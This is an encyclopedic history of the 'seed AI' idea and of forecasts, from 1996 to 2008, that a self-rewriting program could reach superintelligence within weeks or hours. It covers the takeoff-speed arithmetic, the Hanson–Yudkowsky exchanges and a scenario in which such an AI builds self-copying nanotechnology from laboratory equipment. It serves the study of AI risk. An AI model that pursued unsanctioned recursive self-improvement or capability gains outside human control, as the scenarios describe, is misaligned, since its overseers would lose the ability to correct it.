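# Seed AI and the forecast of superintelligence within weeks or hours, 1996 to 2008

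## What a seed AI is and who wrote about it

Seed AI is a term for an artificial intelligence program that starts out less able than a person, understands its own design, and keeps rewriting that design to become more able. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, coined the term in the late 1990s, while still in his teens. He was trying to work out how long a machine would take to far exceed people once it could do AI research. In several texts between 1996 and 2008, he wrote that the rise could be very fast, and in some he put it at weeks or hours.

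The reasoning behind seed AI is older than the term. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

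### The terms

Yudkowsky (1999) gave the plainest definition of a seed AI in *Re: AI*, written during a mailing-list argument in November 1999. He wrote that he had invented the term, and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the overall architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects to atomic specifications. This process is recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements make it better at finding further improvements.

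A simple example shows the difference between improving and improving recursively. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, expected a young seed AI to begin by improving small parts of itself, where its programmers could supply a simple measure of success. Suppose such a program keeps a million facts in an unsorted list and searches from the top whenever it needs one, reading about half a million entries per lookup. The programmers ask it to find the same answers with fewer reads. The program writes a new routine that keeps the list in alphabetical order, checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the fact it needs, and repeats, which reduces a lookup to about twenty reads. It runs both routines on a few thousand test cases, finds that the answers match, and installs the new one.

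A program that speeds up its own lookups has improved itself. The improvement is recursive only if slow lookups had been holding back the program's search for better routines, so that it now finds its next improvement sooner or finds one it would otherwise have missed. Most of the later dispute about the speed of self-improvement concerns how strong this recursive effect is and how long it lasts.

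Two levels of ability mark the start and end of the rise. One is human-equivalent AI, whose general ability roughly matches a person's. Yudkowsky (2001) defined the term in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his longest text of the period. He began with single domains. An AI is human-equivalent in a domain when it can understand the human concepts there and do work as good as a human's. He extended this to general competence "in some sense" and admitted that the definition was ambiguous and arguable.

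Superintelligence is an intellect far above the human level in nearly every domain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from the definition because, although they can do many things no individual can, they are not intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. The 2001 glossary also distinguishes a weak form, which is human thought at enormously higher speed, from a strong form, where the gap is more like that between a human and a chimpanzee. This distinction matters for any forecast because a human-equivalent program might reach the weak form just by moving to much faster computers.

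"Takeoff" means the rise itself. A hard takeoff lasts weeks or hours, and a soft takeoff lasts years or decades. Sources differ on how to classify a takeoff that lasts months. A table in *Creating Friendly AI* lists "months or years" as slow and "weeks or hours" as hard. *AI takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, classifies months as hard. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom classifies both months and years as moderate.

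The 2001 text is also slightly inconsistent. Its glossary gives the length of a hard takeoff as "days or hours", with no mention of weeks. In its table, the slow takeoff ends at "transhumanity", meaning ability substantially beyond the human, while the hard takeoff ends at superintelligence, so the two durations are not directly comparable.

A takeoff is local if it happens inside one project, which gets far ahead of everyone else. The LessWrong entry includes this in its definition of a hard takeoff, but a takeoff's speed doesn't determine whether it is local. Many firms trading improvements could in principle take off together within weeks, and a single secretive project could pull ahead over ten years. Yudkowsky's default scenario in 2001 was both fast and local, with one seed AI becoming superintelligent by itself.

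### The texts, in order of writing

The series begins with Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity". He used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He announced the essay by email on 18 November 1996, when he was seventeen, along with a second page on enhancing human intelligence (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*). In 1998 he wrote that he had got "large chunks of it wrong" (Yudkowsky 1998, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*). He kept revising it for years, and version 1.2.5, dated 27 May 2001, opens with the question "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" (Yudkowsky 2001, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*). A quotation from the essay may therefore have been written up to four and a half years after the 1996 announcement.

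The next text, a set of design notes called "Coding a Transhuman AI", grew out of an objection from Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian. More was sure that human-level AI would come eventually, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent thinkers. In *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*, Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, since cognitive science could in principle answer it, and said that his own attempt to answer it had led to the notes, which he released half finished. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, dated 7 September, offered several joking alternative titles, including "The Art of Seed AIs", so the term was in use at least fourteen months before the email that plainly defined it. In May 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, introduced a rewritten version with the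 words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

Between those two versions, Yudkowsky wrote a plan of action. Members of the Singularitarian mailing list, which he ran, first heard of it in September 1999, and he released the finished text, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), on 1 January 2000. It proposed an open-source AI architecture, a commercial AI industry around it, and a nonprofit institute to pay for the final seed AI. The announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), gave 2010 as the target date "assuming we get started soon", and the plan itself gave 2005 as the preferred date. He set these dates as deadlines rather than forecasts, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would arrive first and thought these dates were early enough to beat them.

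Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky founded the institute within seven months, on 27 July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated purpose in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. By 1 September he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He now thought that a small private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had assumed, and he dropped the industry and the open-source effort from the plan.

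In April 2001 the Institute obtained charitable status, which Yudkowsky (2001) announced to his mailing list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* He described the aim more openly in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a longer notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He wrote that the Institute meant "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond the human level. The people forecasting the takeoff were therefore also raising money to cause it. The organisation took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013, and reissued copies of the early papers carry that name on their title pages.

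Two long documents date from 2001. "General Intelligence and Seed AI" describes how a seed AI might work. *Creating Friendly AI*, released as version 1.0 on 15 June, uses that theory as background and discusses how to make the resulting AI benevolent.

The next paper, *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, is the one most often misdated. Bibliographies list it as Yudkowsky (2007), pages 389 to 501 of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, but Yudkowsky announced a draft on the SL4 mailing list on 7 April 2002. The next day a reader, Houston (2002), in *RE: PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, quoted passages from it and disputed its claims about parallel computing. Two weeks later Yudkowsky (2002), in *PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, sent the abstract to the Extropians, when the book was still to be called *Real AI*.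 The abstract printed in 2007 is nearly word for word the same, apart from "Part" becoming "Section".

This paper was written less than ten months after *Creating Friendly AI*, though it was published six years later. Their differences, including the one over speed, therefore do not reflect years of reconsidering the argument or watching the field develop.

The chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" also appeared after a delay, though a smaller one. Yudkowsky wrote it in 2005, according to the Timelines chronology, and it was published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Of the late texts, only Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, dates entirely from 2008. The two argued in blog posts that November and December, which the Institute later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky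 AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff. One person who followed the debate at the time writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of blog readers watched it, and that Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, as agriculture and industry had.

### Readers, machines and motives

Before the blog, the audience was small and mostly on email. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes the Extropians as techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians active online in the 1990s. Transhumanists favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Prominent members included Hanson, Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Hanson, later Yudkowsky's opponent, and Bostrom, later his editor, thus both came from the circle that read his first drafts. The SL4 list, short for "Shock Level Four", began in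 February 2000 and focused more narrowly on superintelligent AI, transhumanism and risks to human survival. These readers already believed that superintelligence was possible. More's objection is typical because it accepts human-level AI and disputes only what comes next.

These writers had little existing AI to test the argument on. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary dismissed it as a "glorified search tree" that won essentially through brute force. *The Plan to Singularity* ranked Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, as the best existing example of a seed AI or of any AI, though it was then nearly two decades old. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky judged the raw computing power of a human brain to be enormously beyond that of any supercomputer then in existence.

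Yudkowsky's own project had barely started. In *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the first milestone was for the system's parts to work in isolation. The second was for them to produce a single thought together, with the programmers working out every step in advance. Neither he nor his critics had a running system whose rate of improvement they could measure, so the forecasts of this period rest on reasoning about a design.

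At first Yudkowsky wanted the takeoff to come as soon as possible. The 1996 announcement gave "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life. In the 1998 post he traced this goal to a sentence in a book by Vinge, and wrote that when he read it he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. He was sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He wrote that he was willing to accept the death of the entire human race as a consequence, and that his commitment would hardly change if the probabilities of such outcomes were anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent. In November 1999 he still said that he was not worried about a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis.

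Yudkowsky's view changed between 2000 and 2003, when he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. *Creating Friendly AI* dates from those years and shows only part of the change. He still meant to build the machine, but he now wrote that failure could do unlimited harm. He now used the table of takeoff speeds to present the hard takeoff as one of the assumptions a cautious designer should make, as an engineer plans a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. He wrote that he also thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

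## The first timed scenarios, 1996 to 2000

Yudkowsky based his first time estimates on the computer industry. For decades, chip makers had roughly doubled the speed of their products every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law. The people designing the chips did not think any faster as the chips improved. In "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the designers were AIs running on the chips they had just designed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a version of this argument in 1985.

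The blogger Laurel Papworth quoted the central passage in October 2005, in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. She probably used Yudkowsky's revision of May 2001 or a later one, so parts of the passage may not date from 1996.

### Four years, ending in hours

The passage starts from the trend that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky restated this as every two years of work, since designers' work produces the doubling, and then as every two subjective years of work, meaning two years as the designers experience them. The three versions are equivalent for human designers, but an AI's thinking speeds up with its hardware, so it would complete two subjective years of work in less than two calendar years.

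In this scenario, AIs reach human equivalence and take over chip design. They take two years to double their speed. The next doubling also requires two years of work, but they now think twice as fast, so it takes one calendar year. The third doubling takes six months, the fourth three months and the fifth six weeks. In Papworth's quotation, the list ends there and the next word is "Singularity".

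The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to four years. After n doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain.

| Doublings completed | Thinking speed (person = 1) | Time since human equivalence | Time left in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3 years 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 64 | 3 years 11 months | 23 days |
| 8 | 256 | 4 years less 6 days | 6 days |
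| 12 | 4,096 | 4 years less 9 hours | 9 hours |

By the definitions Yudkowsky published in 2001, this is a soft takeoff. The AIs take almost four years to get from human equivalence to any very high speed, and doubling times of weeks or hours appear only in the last rows, when the AIs already think tens or thousands of times faster than people. At exactly four years the formula gives infinite speed, which no physical machine can reach, so the doublings must stop before then. Stopping after the twelfth would end the rise only nine hours early.

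In the same passage, Yudkowsky took current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and found that "the numbers match in: 2021". He added that he would like to do it sooner. Those inputs are used to calculate when a computer equals a brain, so 2021 looks like the start of the series, which would then end in 2025. Since "current" speeds change with every revision of the essay, the 2021 date may well come from 2001 and can't safely be cited as a forecast made in 1996.

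The total of four years depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work, but chip design might get harder. If each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before, the first still takes 2 years. The second needs 2r years of work, which AIs thinking at double speed finish in r calendar years. The third needs 2r² years of work at four times the original speed, so it takes r²/2 years. Each term is r/2 times the last, so the series adds up to 4/(2 − r) years.

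This gives the original four years with r = 1, eight years with r = 1.5, and forty with r = 1.9. At r = 2 the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years, as it did with human designers, and the total time has no finite limit. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Yudkowsky assumes r = 1 in his series and gives no reason for it in the quoted passage. In 1998, Hanson argued that computers had been making engineers more productive for decades, yet Moore's Law had not sped up, so the design work must have been getting harder. This suggests that r was above 1, though it doesn't give a value.

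A second assumption is that designing a faster chip consists entirely of thinking. If three months of each two-year cycle went to making and testing the chip, and faster thinking could not shorten them, twelve doublings would take six and a half years instead of four. The other 21 months would halve with every doubling and never total more than 42 months, but making and testing would still take three months each time. After that, the AIs would achieve a doubling about every three months, which is very fast by ordinary standards, but never within hours.

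Even if its assumptions hold, the series shows only that AIs would think faster. Yudkowsky soon stopped relying on it. In a message of 17 September 1998, he called the argument from Moore's Law "specious" unless it came from a researcher who could describe exactly how to reach a given level of computing power. He still left the passage in the essay, where Papworth found it seven years later. He already had a different argument when he wrote that message, in which the AI gets smarter by rewriting its own code on the hardware it already has.

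### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky's new argument was a reply to Max More, who had objected in a 1998 online colloquium on Vinge's ideas. More accepted that faster hardware would speed up a human-level AI, but he saw no reason why it should quickly become much smarter. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and human cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. One AI might think far faster than one person, he argued, but a community of people can achieve much the same by dividing up the work. A fast thinker would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. More thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries rather than weeks or hours. In 2001 Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff in terms of weeks or hours.

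In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied with a model of three quantities, which he defined most plainly in a later message to the mailing list. Power is raw computing capacity. Efficiency, which he also called optimization, is how well a program uses that capacity. An AI that needs half the processing power of another to find the same solution in the same time is the more efficient of the two. Intelligence is the ability to do interesting things with code or to invent new technology. Yudkowsky admitted that this term was not well defined, and suggested measuring it by performance on particular programming tasks.

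He assumed that power stays fixed in the short term. It grows only over months, as people build better computers, or when the AI becomes clever enough to improve circuits or manufacture new hardware itself. Until then, the AI improves through a loop between the other two quantities. Suppose it rewrites its code so that its present thinking takes up only half of its processor. It can use the other half to search more widely for solutions, which makes it somewhat more intelligent. It may then notice a further saving in its code that it had missed.

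Whether the AI keeps improving depends on how much extra efficiency it gets from a little extra intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote this as de/di, the slope of efficiency against intelligence. If the slope is nearly flat, each round of self-improvement adds less than the one before until the AI stops improving, which he called a bottleneck. The AI might still get past a bottleneck by thinking ten times longer about each problem, as if it had ten times the power, but he doubted that this would work if the obstacle lay deep in the program's design.

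If the slope is steep enough, the AI reaches what he called the Transcend Point. From there, each gain in intelligence increases efficiency, which brings an equal or greater gain in intelligence, or at least one large enough to keep the process going. The AI later reaches a Singularity Point, where it is also increasing its own power. He left open whether the process then continues forever, becomes infinite in a finite time, or dies out unimaginably far above the human level.

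By late September 1998 he was describing the breakthrough more modestly. He wrote that, with power held constant, the gains presumably add up to a finite amount. He counted a large total as a breakthrough and a small one as a bottleneck. His test for a breakthrough was whether the AI ends up able to build nanotechnology or is unambiguously better than people in every domain. His argument therefore depended on a long enough run of gains, not on unlimited growth.

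Yudkowsky placed the main bottleneck at architecture, the overall design of a program as opposed to the efficiency of its individual parts. An optimizing compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions that run quickly, shows why. If it compiles its own source code, the result is a faster compiler. But the faster compiler contains the same optimizations as the old one, so running it on itself again gains nothing. In another message, he compared expecting further gains to the old joke about compressing all of Usenet, the discussion network, into a single byte by running the same compression program repeatedly.

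An AI that understood architecture could go further, because it could invent new tricks and give itself abilities it had never had. He gave one historical example, Lenat's Eurisko. He wrote that its acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new domains for itself, and he took this as a precedent for programs stalling at that point. He guessed that architecture was both the last major obstacle and the Transcend Point, but he attached "no great force" to the claim that no further bottleneck followed.

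He expected no major obstacles after that because of what he called the AI Advantage. An AI with every human ability would also keep the strengths of an ordinary computer program. He imagined a Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, who could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square, blink out for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue searched a million moves, and come back with the answer. For programming, he imagined a "codic cortex" that would perceive code as directly as the human visual cortex perceives shapes. Human programmers lack one, so they write code about as awkwardly as a person without a visual cortex would do geometry. On this view, an AI with all the human abilities would already be well above the human level, and its greatest advantage would be in programming, the skill it needs to improve itself.

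This was his direct answer to More. The AI Advantage makes it plausible that an AI would write code better than its makers, but it does not show that better programming is enough to find a better design for a mind. More had said that faster thinking would not make a major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and the model has no term for how hard such ideas are to find. It also has no unit of time, so each gain in the loop could take a second or a year.

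### How an AI might stall at the human level

Yudkowsky treated More's objection as unresolved. In *Singularity Analysis* he alternates between saying that "Max More, as I said, could be right" and that More "could be wrong", and his case for More is in one respect stronger than More's own.

Yudkowsky observed that all humans operate at about the same level of intelligence. This might be an accident, he wrote, but it might also mark the point where every intelligence gets stuck, so human level was a reasonable guess for where AIs would stop. He conceded that his own "Algernon's Law" of 1996 supported this. It holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, since evolution would otherwise have made the change already.

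He then argued that the human plateau is little evidence of how an AI would develop. Genes, rather than the person, set up the process that wires the brain as it grows, and this process is far less intelligent than the person it produces. A smarter person does not get a smarter wiring process, so the loop from intelligence back to design, on which the model depends, doesn't exist in humans. He concluded that any bottleneck in human evolution lay in the wiring process, which could perhaps optimize an existing design but could hardly invent a new architecture.

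This is a reasonable answer to the inference from the human plateau, but it only removes a reason to expect AIs to stall at the human level and gives no reason to think they won't. To argue that they won't, he cited evidence that intelligence is easy to raise. He wrote that allocating more neurons to a mental ability improves it considerably, basing this on evidence he had personally witnessed, which he said would be hard to prove without further experiments. Deep Thought, a chess computer that preceded Deep Blue, was better evidence that extra computation can produce a real improvement, though only in chess.

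The outcome depended heavily on how much computing power a seed AI would need, which he did not know. He worked through two cases. In the first, human programmers are clumsy compared with the process that wires the brain. Their AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain just to be crude and barely conscious. It might take up a tenth of the world's Internet twenty years on and still run very slowly. But once it had made its code as efficient as a brain, it would need only one per cent of its computing power to think at its old level. It could use the other 99 per cent to become more intelligent, and would easily pass the human level.

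In the second case, human programmers do better than the brain's wiring process. They build an AI that reaches human-equivalent ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power by combining only part of the human mind with the AI Advantage. The AI has no spare hardware to expand into. Its code is already good, and it may be no better than its creators at improving the code further. If intelligence, efficiency and power happen to be related in just the wrong way, the AI could stay at the human level for years, through two or three more doublings of computing power.

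"I think ten years is the upper limit", he wrote, without giving a calculation. At one doubling every two years, two or three doublings take four to six years, so ten years leaves a margin. The limit holds only if more power eventually releases the AI. Elsewhere in the text he acknowledged that it might not, because further progress might need a huge increase in power or intelligence might have sharp and absolute limits. He thought both unlikely because he saw no arguments for either.

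His central estimate, however, was that the AI would meet a bottleneck below the human level, then improve suddenly, passing humanity rapidly and halting only when it could build new technology quickly. He posted extracts, including this estimate and the ten-year limit, to the Extropian list on 7 September 1998 under the title *Human AI to superhuman*. The extracts do not commit him to a hard takeoff in every case, because an AI that stalled at the human level for ten years would take at least that long to go from human equivalence to superintelligence, even if the final jump was very short.

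### The exchange with Hanson

Hanson replied the next day. Yudkowsky had ruled out drawing conclusions from human intelligence, so Hanson asked what else there was to draw them from. He took three lessons from the hundred thousand years that humans had been improving themselves. First, smarter creatures can carry out any given improvement more easily, but they have already made the easy ones. Second, whole economies improve together, rather than single creatures improving themselves. Third, big wins are rare, so growth comes mainly from many small improvements. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long stream of easy big wins when nothing else had.

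Yudkowsky answered that he was reasoning from a design rather than from analogies. "I designed the thing", he wrote, and this was how he thought it would work. In human evolution, one thing improves another ("A" optimized by "B"), whereas a seed AI improves itself ("C" optimized by "C"). Since each gain either sustains self-improvement or does not, he expected sudden jumps separated by periods of no progress, with slow improvement only when people intervened or added computing power. He said he was not certain of this.

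But he did use history for support. He argued that evolution had been stable for long ages and then abruptly produced modern humans, and that AI had progressed through a few big wins, such as neural networks and Eurisko, in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, pointed out that these were analogies too, and disputed both. Hanson argued that if AI rested on half a dozen big insights, a person could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Lenat himself had concluded from Eurisko that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect knowledge in small pieces. Human history showed sudden changes in the rate of growth but not in level; the number of early modern humans, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Hanson accepted that growth might speed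 up again, but thought this fell far short of "AI gods in a few weeks".

Yudkowsky answered Hanson's single-page challenge by summarising five big insights from AI in about a sentence each. He added that a short statement can take years to understand. For example, the essential idea of general relativity, that gravity is a curvature of space-time and not a force, fits into two sentences. His summaries partly meet Hanson's test, but his remark about understanding concedes part of Hanson's point, because the page leaves out whatever a reader needs those years to learn. Yudkowsky also thought that Lenat had drawn the wrong lesson. In his view, Cyc, Lenat's project to collect everyday knowledge piece by piece, had failed all its major goals.

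His main reply was mathematical. In human evolution, he argued, the rate at which ability (y) improves depends on something outside y, such as natural selection. In a seed AI it depends on the ability already reached, which he wrote as y′ = P(y). He used the equation only to show why other people's analogies failed, and said he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow it. Two weeks later he expressed the same idea as a series, in which the AI's first gain in intelligence depends on its power, efficiency and current intelligence, the second depends on the same things after the first gain, and so on. He thought such a series would either go flat or jump, and saw no realistic way for it to produce steady progress.

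Hanson replied, in a passage Yudkowsky quoted on 25 September, that everything depends on the function. If the gains grow ever more slowly as intelligence rises, growth is slower than exponential. An invented example shows that he was right. If each gain equals the square root of the current level, an AI at level 100 gains 10, then about 10.5, 11 and 11.5. Each gain helps produce the next, but the AI's intelligence neither stalls nor jumps.

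Yudkowsky had a second argument, which does not depend on the shape of the curve. Computers and brains work at very different speeds, and a program might be far faster or far slower than a person. He wrote that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if an AI progressed at a pace that looked steady to people. By this argument, his conclusion would hold even in the square-root example. An AI that took a million such steps in an hour would seem to its programmers to have jumped, and one that took a single step in a century would seem to have stopped. But he noted that programmers might be unable to work on anything that happened on other timescales. That exception could cover many cases. People choose projects that run fast enough to be useful and that use up the hardware they can afford, so their choices, rather than coincidence, might explain a pace they can follow.

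On 27 September he gave figures for the idea. Hanson had described an AI with a list of possible improvements, each of which either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. It tries the most promising ideas first. As it improves, it gets through each idea faster, but it also has to try more ideas before one works, and each takes more effort to carry out. The balance between speed and difficulty works the same way as r in the chip series. If each success makes the AI 10 per cent faster and the next success takes 10 per cent more work, improvements arrive at a constant rate. If the work grows by more than that, they slow down.

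Yudkowsky was delighted, and wrote that this was the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. He accepted it for an AI at a fixed level of intelligence, but he counted the whole list as a single step. He thought a given model of AI would either reach its full potential in "a few hours at the most" or bog down in a run that would take centuries. In either case, the programmers would then add some abilities and try again. The estimate of hours applies to one run of one program, and he expected most such runs to fail. It rests on the general argument about machine speed, since nobody had run such a program. Even so, it put the time for an AI to become more intelligent in hours, three years before the 2001 glossary.

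To explain why human progress looked so different, he asked Hanson to imagine a world in which all physicists had exactly the same brainpower. They would not discover the law of gravitation until all of them were Newtons, and would then make no progress towards modern physics until all of them were Einsteins. Real societies advance steadily because they contain people of every ability, and sooner or later a genius ends any period of stagnation. A single AI has one level of ability at a time, so it would have a burst of ideas at each level and then run out. He compared it to a climber on a ladder whose arms grow longer at each rung. If the climber can't reach the next rung in the first few tries, it will stay where it is until a person helps it up.

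Hanson answered that the same problem arises one level up, because programmers also have a list of ideas for changing an AI's architecture and try the best ones first. In a message he forwarded to the mailing list on 1 October, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the levels through which the AI pushes itself. Each time it becomes more intelligent, it can draw up a new list containing ideas it could not have had before. If it can't, it has reached a bottleneck.

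Hanson thought that good ideas run out faster than growing ability can replace them, and Yudkowsky thought that beyond a certain point they do not. Hanson's side had the better evidence, since economies, factories and AI research all showed the pattern he described. But they were arguing about a mind that rewrites its own entire design, and neither of them had an example of that. In an ordered list of his projections on 10 September, Yudkowsky had written "Begin guesses" after the statement that human intelligence can be easily enhanced. The guesses that followed included the sudden jump to far above the human level, which More had doubted.

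### The Plan to Singularity

It was still unclear how far hardware would limit a seed AI. In August 1999 a list member, Jeff Davis, argued that the smallest machine able to run the first version of a seed AI would also set a limit on the last version. He accepted that better code might bring a substantial gain, but questioned how the gain could be unbounded. Yudkowsky replied that a first-stage seed AI would be so inefficient that its own machine should be enough for transhuman intelligence, once an AI of nearly that level was writing the code. He was not sure that it would be enough for superintelligence. This was the first of his two cases from 1998, and he now treated it as the likely one.

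He also rejected Davis's suggestion of running a series of cautious experiments to see how far each design would go, because he thought the last seed AIs would probably be too expensive to run repeatedly. A year earlier, however, he had pictured programmers patiently starting one model after another.

*The Plan to Singularity*, released on 1 January 2000, is built around this single expensive run. Yudkowsky called the finished AI the Last Program and meant to run it on rented supercomputers. In an earlier version of the plan, it would have run on many people's machines over the Internet. Yudkowsky dropped that idea mainly because it would attract public attention and give opponents an obvious target for regulation. He expected to need large-scale funding for the computers and hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would provide most of it.

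Yudkowsky's plan began with an open-source AI architecture, named Aicore, and a new programming language, Flare. The first products would be tools for programmers, starting with an intelligent debugger that would act as the "codic cortex", or brain area for code, that people lack. If these tools made software cheaper to write, companies would adopt them, an industry would grow up around the architecture, and other people would contribute improvements. Later stages included a self-optimizing compiler, then the seed AI project, which he named Elisson, and then a stage he called Transcendence. He expected the core design to take a tremendous amount of original programming, and did not think a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough.

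The deadlines of 2005 and 2010 applied to all this human work. He wrote that he could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. The Singularity Institute planned to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people after finding a major sponsor. He thought a team of that size would probably be enough to finish with unlimited time, but might well be too small to meet either date. Neither date depended on an estimate of how fast an AI would improve itself, and a slower takeoff would only have made them harder to meet.

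The plan also contains the figure closest to the later phrase "weeks or hours". Yudkowsky estimated that an AI already far more intelligent than people would take between a couple of hours and a couple of weeks to build nanotechnology. The estimate begins after the AI's rise in intelligence and covers only the time from a solved design problem to working hardware. He had described how the AI might do this in his message of 17 September 1998. Relying on Drexler for the capabilities of nanotechnology, he wrote that the obstacle was a set of unsolved research problems, including how proteins fold. Once an AI had solved them, it could use existing laboratory equipment, such as a machine that turns DNA sequences into proteins, to make a first device able to copy itself. Copies of that device would then manufacture computers far more powerful than any that existed.

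## How a program was to improve itself, 2001 to 2007

In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to improve in sudden jumps separated by periods of no progress, but he had said little about which parts of its code the program would change, or in what order. He worked on this over the next four years. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he described his rewritten design notes of 2000 as covering both how to build a general intelligence and the problems specific to one that can rewrite its own source code. He followed these notes with "General Intelligence and Seed AI" in 2001, and then with Part III of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper he wrote in 2002 and published in 2007.

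Part III contains the latest version of the argument. The rest of the paper describes the general intelligence a seed AI would need before it could do much for itself. Yudkowsky divided this intelligence into five levels, from code up to deliberate reasoning. In Part III, he assumed that programmers had built at least a crude version of it and considered what would happen next.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

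Yudkowsky divided a process of improvement into an improver and the store of results it adds to. In human evolution, the improver is natural selection and the store is the genes, while in the growth of culture, the improver is the human brain and the store is what people know. Both processes have sped up, because early adaptations for intelligence and language made new designs possible and strengthened the selection for more intelligence, and because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge. But natural selection did not itself improve while it was shaping humans, and the brains that produced modern science are essentially those of 50,000 years ago. He called these processes weakly self-improving, because their results help produce further results but leave the improver roughly as it was.

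A seed AI would be a strongly self-improving process. Its code is both the improver and part of the store, so a good result can make the improver better. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 1998 and added that even people who took control of their own genetics would follow a path very different from a seed AI's.

An invented example shows how this affects growth. If a fixed improver adds 2 per cent a year to a store of knowledge, the store doubles every 35 years, however large it gets. If the improver itself gets better, and goes from adding 0.1 per cent a year to adding 10 per cent, the doubling time falls from almost 700 years to about seven.

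Yudkowsky concluded from the distinction only that the exponential growth of human culture sets no minimum for a seed AI's early progress and no maximum for its later progress. This leaves open how quickly the improver itself gets better, which was Hanson's point in 1998.

The boundary of the improver is also unclear. Yudkowsky's division puts writing, mathematics and scientific method in the store. But people use them to make discoveries, and a physicist who knows calculus is a better improver than one who doesn't. If the improver includes such tools, human culture has long been partly a strong process, and its history is better evidence about seed AI than he allowed. The brain was the only part that stayed fixed, but a seed AI could change every part of itself.

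### Starting from a crude mind

A seed AI uses its own intelligence to improve itself, so it improves little while its intelligence is low. Yudkowsky called this a chicken-and-egg limit. A weaker AI can understand only smaller parts of itself. He wrote that "we cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", and that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

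He was less strict later in the paper. Evolution isn't intelligent, but it produced general intelligence, so in theory an unintelligent program might also set off a run of self-improvement. He found this possibility disturbing because he couldn't think of a way to bring such a program within human morality.

He expected even a little intelligence to help because evolution works without any. Evolution makes small changes and keeps them only if they are useful at once, which rules out some useful changes to the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter words, called codons, but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Assigning a spare codon to a new amino acid would let organisms make new proteins, but it would also change the meaning of every existing gene that contains that codon, and almost everything that depends on those genes would fail. The change could work only alongside millions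 of others at the same moment. A programmer who changes the meaning of a command can find every use of it and edit them all together, and a program that understood its own code could do the same.

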